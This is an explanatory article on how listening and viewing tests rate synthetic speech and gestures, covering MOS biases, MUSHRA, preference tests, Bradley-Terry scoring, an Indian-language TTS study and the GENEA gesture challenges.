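Tacotron 2, a neural text-to-speech system from Google, scored a MOS of 4.53 in the 2018 paper that introduced it, which described its quality as close to natural human speech. It scored 4.20 in a 2020 paper and 3.01 in a 2022 paper. This drop of 1.52 points is more than a third of the scale's four-point range, but it does not by itself show that the system got worse.

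Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected the three scores, suggest that researchers may have been narrowing the range without meaning to. In 2018 the other systems in a test were often much worse than Tacotron 2, and by 2022 many were better. But the papers also used different listeners, sentences, training data, system settings, rating steps and vocoders (the part of a system that produces the sound wave), so some of the drop may be a real difference in quality between versions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the original 2018 version beside the later ones.

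Comparing scores from different papers can easily mislead. A new system that scores 4.3 in its own paper appears to beat Tacotron 2's 2020 score and lose to its 2018 score, but neither comparison is valid. Adding a much worse system to a test can raise the new system's score, so readers need to see the scores of every system the judges heard, even the weakest. When researchers repeated one test unchanged a year later, the scores were stable, but two papers rarely use the same set-up.

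The same problem affects pooled ratings. Cooper (2025) writes in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* that researchers cannot combine ratings from separate MOS tests into a larger dataset, which is why the 187 systems had to be rated together. The conditions of a test also affect programs that learn to predict ratings from it. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) warns that programs that ignore range-equalising bias may underestimate the quality of high-quality speech. In that contest, an existing program trained on the original 187-system ratings ranked the 46 best systems fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 with human judgments, but the correlation was only 0.61 for the best 23.

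### When most samples score near the top

When most voices in a test are very good, their scores on a five-point scale bunch up near 5 and the differences between them can disappear. This is called the ceiling effect. Suppose 80 of 100 judges give voice A a 5, 90 give voice B a 5, and the rest choose 4. The voices score 4.8 and 4.9. If a recording of a person also scores 4.9, voice B seems to match human speech. But perhaps 60 of the judges who gave both B and the recording a 5 would have preferred the recording if they had heard the two together, and two ratings of 5 can't show that preference.

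Synthetic speech is now often good enough for this to happen. Yang and colleagues write that MOS saturates as quality improves, which hides differences among the best systems and makes the results more sensitive to listeners' personal preferences. Researchers can then conclude that systems are equally good when the test was just unable to separate them. In the singing contest, Huang and colleagues concluded that the top systems had reached human-level naturalness, because English listeners' ratings of three of them did not differ significantly from their ratings of real singers. The Japanese panel gave three systems higher average scores than the real singers in one of the two tasks. Neither result shows that listeners couldn't tell the best systems from real singers in a direct comparison.

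Judges can spread their ratings over the whole scale and still bunch them at the top. In Cooper and Yamagishi's narrowest test, judges gave some 1s, but high ratings still dominated. The two effects can also reinforce each other. If a test of excellent voices includes one terrible voice, judges can use the bottom of the scale for that one, which leaves the excellent voices sharing the top step or two. Removing the terrible voice should let judges use more of the scale to separate the others.

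Choosing the test sentences by how much the systems differ on them can also reveal differences that a random selection might miss. Cooper describes a method in which researchers compute how much the systems' versions of each sentence differ acoustically, then play the sentences with the largest differences to judges. But this exaggerates how often users would notice the differences, since two voices that differ clearly on one sentence in fifty may sound the same in daily use. The simplest way to detect small differences is a preference test, and *TTSDS2* recommends the graded kind for fine distinctions when absolute scores may saturate.

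### Rating versions side by side

MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", is a compromise between rating samples alone and comparing them in pairs. It comes from ITU-R, ITU-T's sister body for radio and broadcasting. Engineers designed it for codecs, the programs that compress audio for storage or transmission and then rebuild it. A trial works as follows:

1. The judge hears the original recording, labelled as the reference.
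2. The judge then sees a row of unlabelled buttons. Most play versions of the same recording from the systems under test, one plays an exact copy of the reference (the hidden reference), and at least two play deliberately damaged copies (the anchors).
3. The judge can replay the versions and switch between them at will, and rates each from 0 to 100. Five equal bands of the scale carry labels from "bad" to "excellent".
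4. After the test, researchers usually discard the ratings of any judge who gave the hidden reference less than 90 in more than 15% of the trials.

The anchors are usually copies of the recording with the high frequencies removed. The low anchor keeps frequencies up to 3.5 kilohertz, roughly the range of an old telephone line, and the middle anchor keeps those up to 7 kilohertz. With the hidden reference as a clear example of 100 and the low anchor as a clear example of poor quality, judges should be less likely to give a good codec a 20 merely because it is the worst of three good ones.

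Side-by-side rating also removes much of the effect of some judges being stricter than others. If a strict judge gives two codecs 60 and 50 and a generous one gives them 85 and 75, their scores for each codec differ by 25 points, but both rate the first codec 10 points higher. Since every judge rates every version, researchers can analyse these 10-point differences instead of the raw scores. That is why MUSHRA usually needs fewer judges than a test in which each person rates samples one at a time.

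All of this works better for codecs than for speech synthesis, for the reasons in the table.

| Part of the test | For a codec | For a synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The exact sound that the codec should reproduce | One of many good ways to say the sentence |
| Hidden reference | A judge who marks it down has made a mistake | A judge may honestly prefer a synthetic version |
| Anchors | Muffled, which is a common fault of heavy compression | Muffled, but with a person's rhythm and intonation |

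A judge who compares speech with a single reference can, like a program, mark down a reading that is different but just as good. If an actor stresses "she" in "I never said she took the money" and a synthetic voice stresses "never", the judge will hear a difference and may take points off for it. If the actor sounded bored, the synthetic version may even be better, but the instructions don't let the judge score it above the reference.

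Muffled anchors also make naturalness harder to rate. Judges who compare a muffled recording of a person with a clear but robotic voice have to choose between sound quality and human likeness, as they do when a question is vague. An old speech synthesiser would make a better low anchor for naturalness, but researchers would all have to use the same one to compare their results.

Researchers who tested MUSHRA with Hindi and Tamil speakers in 2024 found that the human reference unfairly lowered the scores of modern synthetic voices, and that judges interpreted the loose instructions differently. Allowing judges to rate synthetic speech above the human recording made the ratings fairer to voices that surpass it. This change also removes a useful check, because a low rating for the hidden copy of that recording no longer proves that a judge was careless. When the researchers gave judges more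 detailed guidelines, the ratings varied less.

*A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025) uses side-by-side comparison without a reference. Judges heard samples in batches of five and could compare them before rating. The researchers used quality estimates from a pilot study to make sure that every batch contained a wide range of quality, so judges didn't have to guess from the first few samples how bad the others would be. They also discarded the answers of anyone who gave a human voice the same rating as a heavily degraded synthetic one. The method suits a dataset that has to cover every level of quality, but it is poor at separating two excellent voices because the bad samples in each batch push both ratings toward the top of the scale.

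### What anchors don't fix

Anchors at both ends of the scale don't stop the other samples from shifting the scores in between. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a MUSHRA test in which Zielinski and colleagues kept the anchors the same but changed the mix of other samples. Scores shifted depending on whether most of the samples were good or bad. Similarly, ratings of the 2013 Blizzard voices fell by a point when better voices were added. A MUSHRA score of 70 from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a 70 from another, even if both used the standard anchors.

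The judges may also disagree about the anchors. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio quality with 42 listeners in three groups, one group rated the middle anchor almost as low as the low anchor. Its members were trained to hear faults in audio but typically had never taken a MUSHRA test, while those in the most experienced group had typically taken ten. The researchers suspect that the standard training procedure and its terminology led the newcomers to mark the middle anchor down. A codec close in quality to the middle anchor would look better or worse compared with it, depending on which group judged them.

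Zielinski also found that English-speaking judges put the two lowest ratings on the MUSHRA scale close together, while German-speaking judges spread them further apart. One explanation is that "bad" and "poor" are nearly synonyms in English, whereas the German labels are easier to tell apart. An anchor gives judges an example of poor sound, but they still have to match it to a label, and how far apart the labels seem depends on the language.

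## Setting up and analysing a preference test

In a preference test, a judge chooses the better of two samples instead of giving each one a label, so the perceived distance between "bad" and "poor" no longer matters. Each sample is the reference for the other. Yasuda and Toda (2024), in *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning*, argue that this protects the test from range-equalising bias and several other distortions of rating scales. The statistics are also simpler because choosing the better sample gives only a win or a loss. The result still depends on how researchers pair the samples, which answers they allow and how they combine the choices.

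### What judges hear and how they answer

In an AB test, the simplest preference test, both systems must say the same sentence so that listeners don't choose a clip for its content. *TTS Evaluation*, a practical guide, gives the example of an Arabic system trained with and without diacritics, the marks that show short vowels. The researcher generates 15 to 20 test sentences with both versions, then shuffles the order of the sentences for each listener and the order of the versions within each pair. The researcher also adds two pairs in which one clip is clearly better, to catch listeners who aren't paying attention.

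Shuffling the order matters because some judges favour one position. If listeners choose the first of two equally good clips 55% of the time, a system whose clips always come first will win by 55 to 45 without being any better. Researchers can't fix this afterwards by relabelling the clips. In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026), more comparisons had clip A as the majority answer than clip B, so the researchers swapped the labels on some of them until the totals were almost equal. This balances the dataset, but if judges favoured clip A because of its position, their answers still contain that bias.

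Listeners can also prefer a clip because it is louder. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of automated speech judges, fifteen listeners compared pairs of clips, and their choices confirmed that people notice a difference in volume even when it is unrelated to quality. Cooper and colleagues advise checking for volume differences between systems and mention a standard tool that evens them out.

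Researchers also have to decide whether judges may call a tie. A judge forced to choose between two equal clips has to guess, which adds noise, but a tie option lets a bored judge avoid deciding. If ties are allowed, researchers also have to decide how to count them. In *From Script to Drama* (2026), a paper on generating spoken dialogue, judges compared the new system with a rival, VoxCPM2. The new system had 52 wins, 15 ties and 23 losses. The table shows three ways to turn these counts into a win rate.

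| What happens to the 15 ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 52 / 75 | 69% |
| Counted as half a win each | 59.5 / 90 | 66% |
| Counted as judgments without a win | 52 / 90 | 58% |

A paper that reports only "preferred 69% of the time" should say what happened to the ties.

*SpeechCritic* (2026) combines both designs for speech translated from English. Judges first chose the better translation overall, with no tie allowed. They then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, where they could answer "tie". Three judges rated most pairs, and three votes without ties always produce a majority. The majority was two to one for 309 of 584 Spanish pairs (53%) and 238 of 578 Japanese pairs (41%). Judges choosing at random would split two to one 75% of the time, so these judges did share some preferences, but many translations won by only one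 vote, which is hidden if only the majority choice is reported.

A graded preference test is called comparison MOS, or CMOS. Judges in *VoiceStar* (2025), a text-to-speech paper, chose from seven options, from "A is much more natural" through "equally natural" to "B is much more natural". Researchers usually code such answers from −3 to +3 and average them. The *VoiceStar* judges could not answer until both clips had played to the end. They were also told not to penalise a clip for starting or ending in the middle of a word, since some clips were random cuts from longer recordings.

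The top system can differ between CMOS and MOS. In *TTSDS2*, listeners rated 20 systems with both methods, comparing each system with a recording of a person for CMOS. The table shows the top system on each measure.

| Source of the speech | MOS (1 to 5) | CMOS against a real recording (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 3.70 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.13 |
| E2-TTS | 3.41 ± 0.13 | −0.23 ± 0.18 |
| Vevo | 3.36 ± 0.14 | +0.08 ± 0.18 |

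E2-TTS leads on MOS by 0.05, well within the margins of error, while Vevo leads on CMOS by 0.31, which is probably more than chance. That fits the usual view that comparisons are more sensitive than single ratings. But Vevo scores 0.34 below real speech on MOS, far outside the margins of error, and level with real speech on CMOS. Here the single ratings showed a gap that the comparisons did not, so a researcher who ran only the CMOS test could have concluded that Vevo matched human speech.

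### Adding a reference or more samples

*Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) describes the ABX test, in which the judge hears A, B and a reference X, usually real speech, and decides whether A or B is closer to X in naturalness or intonation. If the reference plays first, researchers call it an XAB test. The test suits voice conversion, where X is a recording of the person the software should imitate. It suits naturalness less well, because a good reading can be marked down for differing from the reference, as in MUSHRA. Audio engineers use "ABX" for a different test, in which X is an exact copy of A or B and the listener has to identify which. A score near 50% suggests that the listener can't hear the difference.

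In best-worst scaling, the judge hears a few samples and picks the best and the worst. If a judge hears samples A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, those two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. A simple score for each system is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A system that appears 40 times and is picked as best 18 times and worst 6 times scores (18 − 6) / 40 = 0.30. *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020) says that the method handles many systems and separates them better than MOS or preference tests.

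In ranking by elimination, the judge removes the weakest version of a sentence, then the weakest of those left, until only one remains. With seven versions, six decisions give an order for all 21 pairs. But the judge has to keep more clips in mind and will probably replay them.

Experiments only partly support the idea that comparisons distinguish systems better than ratings do. Kayyar Lakshminarayana, Dittmar and colleagues (2023) compared ranking by elimination with absolute category rating and got statistically similar results, even for systems that sounded much alike. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, ran new MOS, AB and best-worst tests on some samples from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. The three tests were about equally valid. The researchers also measured how fast listeners worked and asked how easy, engaging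 and likeable each test was. They concluded that MOS, which many choose for convenience, may be neither the fastest nor the easiest test. Listeners seemed to like the best-worst test less, which offsets its theoretical advantages.

The 2013 voices differed from one another much more than today's best voices do, so the same agreement may not hold for today's best. It did not hold in the latest Blizzard Challenge. Researchers who reran whole tests also found AB results more repeatable than results from separate MOS tests.

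### Spending judgments on close pairs

With n systems there are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so seven systems make 21 pairs and 27 make 351. At 100 judgments per pair and 15 seconds per judgment, comparing every pair would take about 9 hours of listening for seven systems and 146 hours for 27. To reduce the listening time, researchers often compare each rival only with their own new system, as in *From Script to Drama*, but then no judge compares two rivals directly.

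Yasuda and Toda let a sorting algorithm choose the pairs. They took 27 of the entries in the 2023 singing contest, including recordings of real singers, and asked 321 Japanese listeners which of two clips sounded more natural. The algorithm works like this:

1. It starts from a provisional order (here the contest's MOS ranking) and splits it into ever smaller groups.
2. It merges the groups two at a time. To merge two sorted groups, it only needs to compare the systems at the front of each group, move one of them into the merged list and repeat.
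3. For each comparison, it collects judgments until one system is clearly ahead, or until it has 240.
4. When the sorting is finished, it spends the rest of the budget on the pairs with the least certain results.

A pair counts as clearly decided when the following margin drops to 0.0877 or less, where r is the number of judgments so far and p is one system's share of the wins:

margin = √( ln(4r² / 0.05) / (2r) ) − |p − 0.5|

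One system won its first 14 judgments against another. This made the square root 0.587 and the margin 0.087, so the algorithm stopped there. After the extra judgments in the final phase, the same system had still won 88% of 152. The algorithm sorted all 27 systems by comparing 83 pairs with 15,248 judgments, whereas requiring 240 judgments for each of the 351 pairs would have taken 84,240. This left 9,712 of the total budget of 24,960 for the final phase. The largest number of judgments, 663, was for a pair that ended almost level, at 50% each after rounding. That is a good use of judgments if the aim is a full ranking, but a developer who only wants to find the best voice would gain little from comparing two such similar systems near the bottom.

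One of the algorithm's early decisions was wrong. It declared the contest's baseline system, B01, the winner over an entry called T02 after B01 won 17 of their first 18 judgments. After 331 judgments, T02 had won 54%. Such a lopsided start would happen less than once in 10,000 tries if the judgments were independent. More likely, one or two confused or careless listeners supplied most of the first 18. The formula assumes independent judgments, so it doesn't protect against this, and it would be safer to cap how many judgments one person can contribute to a pair before it closes.

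The preference test separated mid-ranked systems that the contest's MOS scores had not separated. Yasuda and Toda credit this to the choice format, which avoids squeezing scores together. However, they collected 24,960 judgments, compared with 13,440 ratings in the MOS test, and used a different panel, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

Other methods also concentrate on close pairs. *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2023) describes ASAP, which is more likely to select pairs of images that are close in quality. *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (2020) collects category ratings first, then uses paired comparisons only for similar or uncertain cases. Yasuda and Toda consider such two-stage tests redundant, although their own experiment started from an existing MOS ranking.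 Sorting from a poor starting order would have taken at most 104 pairs, still far fewer than 351.

Adaptive selection makes raw win rates misleading. If the best system mostly meets the second best, it may win only 52% of its comparisons, while a mediocre system that mostly meets terrible ones wins 80%. Researchers therefore need a score that accounts for the strength of each system's opponents.

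### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each system a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A system three times as strong as its rival should win 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. The chance that B wins is b / (a + b), so the odds of an A win, P / (1 − P), are simply a / b. Since strengths multiply, it is convenient to use a logarithmic scale, on which they add. Chess players know one as the Elo scale, after the physicist Arpad Elo, and public voting sites for AI systems have made it familiar. Each strength becomes a score R, with a = 10^(R_A / 400), which gives:

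P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Solving for the gap between the scores gives:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀( P / (1 − P) )

The number 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of 10 to 1. If system A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with system B, the odds are 70 / 30 ≈ 2.33. Their base-10 logarithm is about 0.368, so A leads by 400 × 0.368, or about 147 points.

| Score gap | Expected win rate |
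|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 147 | 70% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The 147-point estimate needs a margin of error. Cooper and colleagues recommend the binomial test for paired choices, or the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probabilities of wins and losses. For 70 wins in 100, the 95% interval is 60% to 79%, or about 71 to 228 points. Two equal systems would produce a result at least this lopsided about 8 times in 100,000. For 53 wins in 100, the interval is 43% to 63%, so the test doesn't show which system is better. It doesn't show that they are equal either, since A might really win 63% of the time. Cooper and colleagues warn reviewers to be careful with claims that systems are equivalent because no significant difference was found.

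With more than two systems, researchers look for the set of scores that makes all the observed choices most probable. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), in which people chose which of two renderings was closer to a reference excerpt, shows the usual method. Each judgment contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its winner, and a computer finds the scores that make the total as large as possible. With the strength written as a = e^θ, one win for A over B contributes:

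θ_A − ln( e^θ_A + e^θ_B )

If θ_A rises slightly, this term rises at a rate of 1 − P(A beats B), and the term for a loss falls at a rate of P(A beats B). The total is at its maximum when the rises and falls cancel, which happens when:

A's actual wins = the sum of P(A beats opponent) over all of A's comparisons

The fitted scores give each system as many expected wins as it actually won. Ties need a rule or an extended model. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) cites several such extensions, including one from 1967.

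The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody compared. Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 judgments and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 2.33 and 1.5, so the predicted odds of A beating C are 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, a win rate of 78%. Adaptive tests rely on these predictions when they skip pairs.

### When one order doesn't fit

All of this assumes that a single strength score for each system explains every choice. Suppose researchers compare A with C, and A wins only 65 of 100 comparisons where the model predicted 78. Refitting the scores to all 300 judgments gives expected win rates of 65% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 70% for A over C, each about five points from the observed rate. The refitted model still matches each system's total wins, so someone who checked only the totals would see no problem.

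The worst case is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each wins by 70 to 30, every system has 100 wins in 200 comparisons and the model gives all three the same score. It then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and a reader who sees only the ranking would conclude that judges had no preferences.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a paper on learning from human preferences, cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, judges may choose A over B for its warmth and B over C for its clear pronunciation, but choose C over A because A's faint hiss becomes obvious next to C's clean recording. A panel can also produce a cycle even if each judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three voices A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats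 A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to choices made by language models, fitting a mixture of several rankings instead of one.

The same paper allows for a share of random choices. This also matters with human panels, because careless judges make systems look closer together than they are. If 20% of the answers are random, a true win rate of 90% shrinks to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the gap falls from 382 points to 263.

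*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that fitting a single order to data with cycles distorts the ranking, most of all when the data are plain wins and losses. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the fitted one. The check needs enough judgments on every pair, so it isn't possible if the test skipped most pairs.

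In a paired test, a 70% win rate for A could mean that 70% of people always prefer A, or that everyone prefers A on 70% of sentences. A company could usefully offer a choice of two voices in the first case but not in the second. Giving each judge many sentences helps to separate the two explanations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of judge in a mixed panel, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. Ranking by elimination is therefore worth considering when tastes are likely to differ.

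### Seven voices in ten Indian languages

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, April 2026) reports a preference test of seven text-to-speech systems in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The test collected over 120,000 comparisons from 1,915 native speakers in 22 states, or about 63 per judge. Only 114 of the judges were in the oldest age group, 40 to 65.

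The 5,357 test sentences covered 16 subject areas. Many mixed English words into the Indian language, as speakers often do in conversation. To test whether the voices could read numerals, formulas and symbols aloud, 1,752 sentences kept them in their written form. Language experts checked every sentence. To qualify, judges had to pick the cleaner of two recordings, then justify their choices in a second test and complete training. When a system offered several voices, the researchers compared only voices of the same gender.

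In each comparison, judges saw the text, heard two anonymous clips in random order and chose "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The website then locked this answer, and judges compared the same clips on six attributes: intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, hallucinations (skipped words or unintended sounds) and noise. Anand and colleagues put the overall choice first so that it would reflect an immediate impression, uninfluenced by the detailed questions.

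The next table gives the scores from their Bradley-Terry fit. The last column is calculated from the scores with the 400-point formula.

| System | Score | Win rate against all opponents | Languages | Expected win rate of Gemini against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1,129 ± 3 | 70% | 10 | – |
| Eleven Labs v3 | 1,056 ± 2 | 57% | 9 | 60% |
| Sonic 3 | 1,051 ± 3 | 56% | 8 | 61% |
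| Bulbul v3 Beta | 1,022 ± 3 | 52% | 9 | 65% |
| Speech 2.8 HD | 994 ± 6 | 47% | 2 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini TTS | 943 ± 4 | 40% | 5 | 74% |
| Indic F5 | 806 ± 3 | 19% | 10 | 87% |

Gemini leads Eleven Labs by 72 points, so it should win about 60% of their direct comparisons. The paper gives no head-to-head counts to check this, but its overall win rates allow a rougher check. Gemini's expected win rate, averaged over its six opponents and weighted by each opponent's total number of comparisons, is 69%, and the judges chose it 70% of the time. For Indic F5, the lowest-scoring system, the expected rate is 20% and the actual rate is 19%. This agreement confirms that the scores follow the 400-point formula. It doesn't test whether a single order of strength fits the judges' choices, because the fitting method makes expected and actual wins agree for every system. The researchers have released the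 data, so others can run that test on each pair of systems.

Some evidence suggests that a single ranking is too simple here. Gemini came first in nine of the ten languages and was nearly level with Eleven Labs in Marathi, but the order of the three systems behind it varied by language. Bulbul v3 Beta scored 1,048 on sentences with symbols, level with Eleven Labs and Sonic, but 1,013 on sentences with the symbols spelled out, well behind both. Speech 2.8 HD, fifth overall, came first on a set of stress-test sentences. Its overall score is based on only two languages, so a company choosing a voice for Tamil should look at the results for Tamil.

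Eleven Labs and Sonic share second place because the researchers rank one system above another only if its whole confidence interval is above the other's. The two are 5 points apart, so the higher-scoring system is expected to win 51% of comparisons between them. Even if a larger test confirmed this gap, few customers would notice it.

To find out what drove the choices, Anand and colleagues trained a program to predict the overall answer from the six detailed ones. It predicted the preferred system 86% of the time on five languages it hadn't seen in training. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions, followed by liveliness and voice quality. Hallucinations and noise contributed least, which the researchers put down to most of the systems already doing well on both. This doesn't mean that listeners would tolerate a voice that often skipped words.

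The 86% may overstate how well the detailed answers explain the overall choice. Locking the overall choice stops the detailed questions from influencing it, but judges still answered those questions knowing which voice they had picked. Someone who has just chosen clip B may say B has better expression to be consistent. Asking some judges the detailed questions without the overall one would show how much this matters.

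The researchers also measured how many judges and sentences were needed for a stable ranking, which they defined as a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between the ranking from a smaller sample and the full ranking. This took about 100 judges with seven systems and about 200 with five. Five systems probably needed more judges partly because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90 among five systems but only to 0.96 among seven, which still meets the 0.95 target. With 200 judges, the ranking became stable after about 1,000 sentences for five or seven systems and 500 for three.

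The scores took longer to stabilise than the ranking. With panels of 100 or 200, the confidence intervals were still 17 to 21 points wide on average, several times the gap between Eleven Labs and Sonic. Panels of that size can therefore easily separate Gemini from Indic F5, but they can't reliably order the systems in second and third place.

### What a winning score leaves out

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the model depends only on differences between scores, so researchers have to fix the level by some rule, such as making the scores add up to zero. The seven scores in the Indian study average 1,000. If Indic F5 were removed and the other gaps stayed the same, recentring the scores on 1,000 would lower every remaining system by 32 points, even though no judge had changed an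 answer. A score of 1,050 therefore doesn't show whether a voice is good enough to use.

A preference test ranks one voice first even when all the voices are poor. A "Both Bad" option lets judges record that both voices in a pair are poor, but a table of scores doesn't show this, so researchers should also report how often judges chose it. They can also include a human recording as one of the systems, as *TTSDS2* does, so that each voice's score can be compared with a real speaker's.

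A plain choice also doesn't record the size of a difference, as *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* notes. Suppose two voices are identical except for a faint click that nearly everyone hears, and 95% of judges choose the one without it, a gap of 512 points. Two completely different acting styles might split the same judges 60 to 40, a gap of only 70 points. The win rate measures how much judges agree, and they can agree about something trivial. A −3 to +3 scale would probably distinguish these cases, because most judges would rate the voice with the click "slightly" worse, while the acting styles would attract strong ratings in both directions.

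## Judging talking faces and gestures

Researchers ask raters for up to three judgments of a talking face: how realistic the picture looks, how natural the motion is, and how well the motion matches the sound. These can differ within one video, since a blurred mouth may move in time with the speech, a sharp face may barely move, and natural lip movements may not match the words. Animated bodies need the same three judgments, because hands can move gracefully without relating to what is said. A single vote for the better video combines all three, so a developer whose system loses can't tell what to fix.

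Even when judges rate the voice and the face separately, one may affect their rating of the other, because people combine what they see with what they hear. In 1976 the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald reported that many people hear "da" when the sound "ba" accompanies a video of someone saying "ga". Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) cite this McGurk effect in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* and add that gestures can have a similar influence. Badly timed lip movements may therefore make a clear voice sound slurred and lead judges to rate it lower.

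Sound also affects how people rate movement. Kucherenko and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on facial motion in which judges who could hear the speech responded to what the speakers said instead of to their non-verbal behaviour. Judges may also rate a movement higher because they like the voice paired with it.

### Rating silent videos side by side

The organisers of the GENEA challenges, held in 2020, 2022 and 2023, deal with this problem by turning the sound off. The challenges compare programs that generate gestures from recorded speech. Every team trains its program on the same motion capture data, three-dimensional recordings of people moving while they talked. The organisers show every program's output on the same animated figure. In 2022 the figure had no eyes or mouth, so judges could watch only the body, and the camera left out the feet so that sliding feet wouldn't lower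 the ratings.

Ten teams took part that year. The organisers chose 48 stretches of speech, about ten seconds each, and tested human-likeness as follows:

1. The judge opens a page with eight silent videos. All eight belong to the same stretch of speech, but each shows motion from a different source. One always shows the captured motion of the real speaker.
2. The judge answers the question "How human-like does the gesture motion appear?" by setting a slider from 0 to 100 for each video.
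3. After a training page, the judge rates ten such pages, or 80 videos.
4. Four of the 80 videos are attention checks, in which a message tells the judge to set the slider to a certain number. The organisers exclude anyone who fails two or more.

The page resembles a MUSHRA trial and uses the same scale, but it has no labelled reference, and judges don't have to give any video 100. Synthetic motion can therefore score higher than captured human motion, as a system called GestureMaster did in 2022. In the full-body test, 121 judges gave GestureMaster a median of 71 and the human motion 70. In the upper-body test, 150 judges gave GestureMaster a median of 69 and the human motion 63.

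GestureMaster selects and joins clips of recorded human motion, so judges were largely watching real human movement. The captured motion was also imperfect, especially in the fingers, and some judges found it odd on a figure without a face. The result shows that generated motion can look better than a particular recording on a particular figure, but not that it is more humanlike than human movement in general.

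The organisers compared ratings within each page, as with MUSHRA, and found significant differences between 40 of the 45 pairs in the full-body test and 53 of the 55 pairs in the upper-body test.

### Pairing motion with the wrong speech

Silent videos can't show whether gestures fit the words. In the first challenge, described in *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021), the organisers tested this with the same sliders and the sound on. They told judges to ignore motion quality and rate only how appropriate the motion was for the speech. As a low point for the scale, they included real human motion paired with the wrong stretch of speech.

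That mismatched motion came second, ahead of every synthetic system. Judges evidently couldn't ignore how human the figure looked, so the ratings were a poor measure of how well the gestures matched the speech. The organisers dropped the method for the next challenge.

The GENEA Challenge 2022 used a preference test in which both videos came from the same system and played the same speech. One video showed the motion generated for that speech, and the other showed motion generated for a different stretch of speech, cut to the same length. Judges chose the figure whose motion better matched the speech, or answered that the two were equal. Both videos should look about equally human, so judges had little basis for choosing other than the match. If a system ignores the speech, its matching video should win about 50% of the time, however good the motion looks.

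The organisers counted each tie as half a win. For the captured human motion in the full-body test, judges chose the matching video 590 times and the mismatched one 163 times, and called 138 pairs equal. The score is (590 + 69) / 891 = 74.0%. The table compares this score with those of three of the synthetic sources.

| Source of full-body motion | Median human-likeness (0 to 100) | Preference for the matching video |
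|---|---|---|
| Captured human motion | 70 | 74.0% |
| GestureMaster | 71 | 57.1% |
| IVI Lab | 36 | 60.5% |
| Older system that used only the text of the speech | 27.5 | 51.6% |

GestureMaster looked as human as the real speaker, but its gestures were much less specific to the speech. The IVI Lab system looked far less human but had the highest matching score of any synthetic system. The text-only system's score was indistinguishable from chance. The real speaker scored only 74%, probably because many gestures suit many sentences. That makes 74% a more realistic ceiling than 100%, and the best synthetic system got less than halfway from chance to that ceiling.

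The matching test needed more people because each judge gave half as many answers. The organisers recruited 247 judges for the full-body version and 304 for the upper-body version, which gave about 890 and 990 answers per source. Even so, the test separated the systems poorly. In the upper-body version, the real speaker beat all ten synthetic systems, but no synthetic system was significantly better than another.

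The way ties are counted affects how systems rank. In the upper-body version, the system TransGesture had 282 wins, 159 losses and 548 ties. It scores 56% if each tie counts as half a win, which places it third among the synthetic systems. It scores 64% and comes first if ties are left out, although judges also rated its motion the least human-like of all. A system whose two videos look much the same will get many ties.

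The test also measures something narrower than "appropriateness", the organisers' name for it. A figure that makes calm, open-handed gestures suited to any sentence would score 50%, even if viewers found them appropriate. The question also asked about rhythm, intonation and meaning together, so a high score doesn't show whether the gestures followed the rhythm of the speech or its meaning.

### The 2023 challenge and practice elsewhere

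*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) covers the next round, which had 12 new entries and two older systems for comparison. A panel of 200 rated human-likeness, and this time no system beat the captured human motion, though two came close. A panel of 600 took the matching test, where most entries scored slightly above chance and far below the real speaker.

In a third test, the organisers used 423 judges to assess whether the gestures suited the behaviour of the other person in the conversation. The best systems scored barely above chance. This may be partly because judges miss subtle movements in a short video, such as a listener's nod or a turn towards the other speaker, rather than because the programs did badly.

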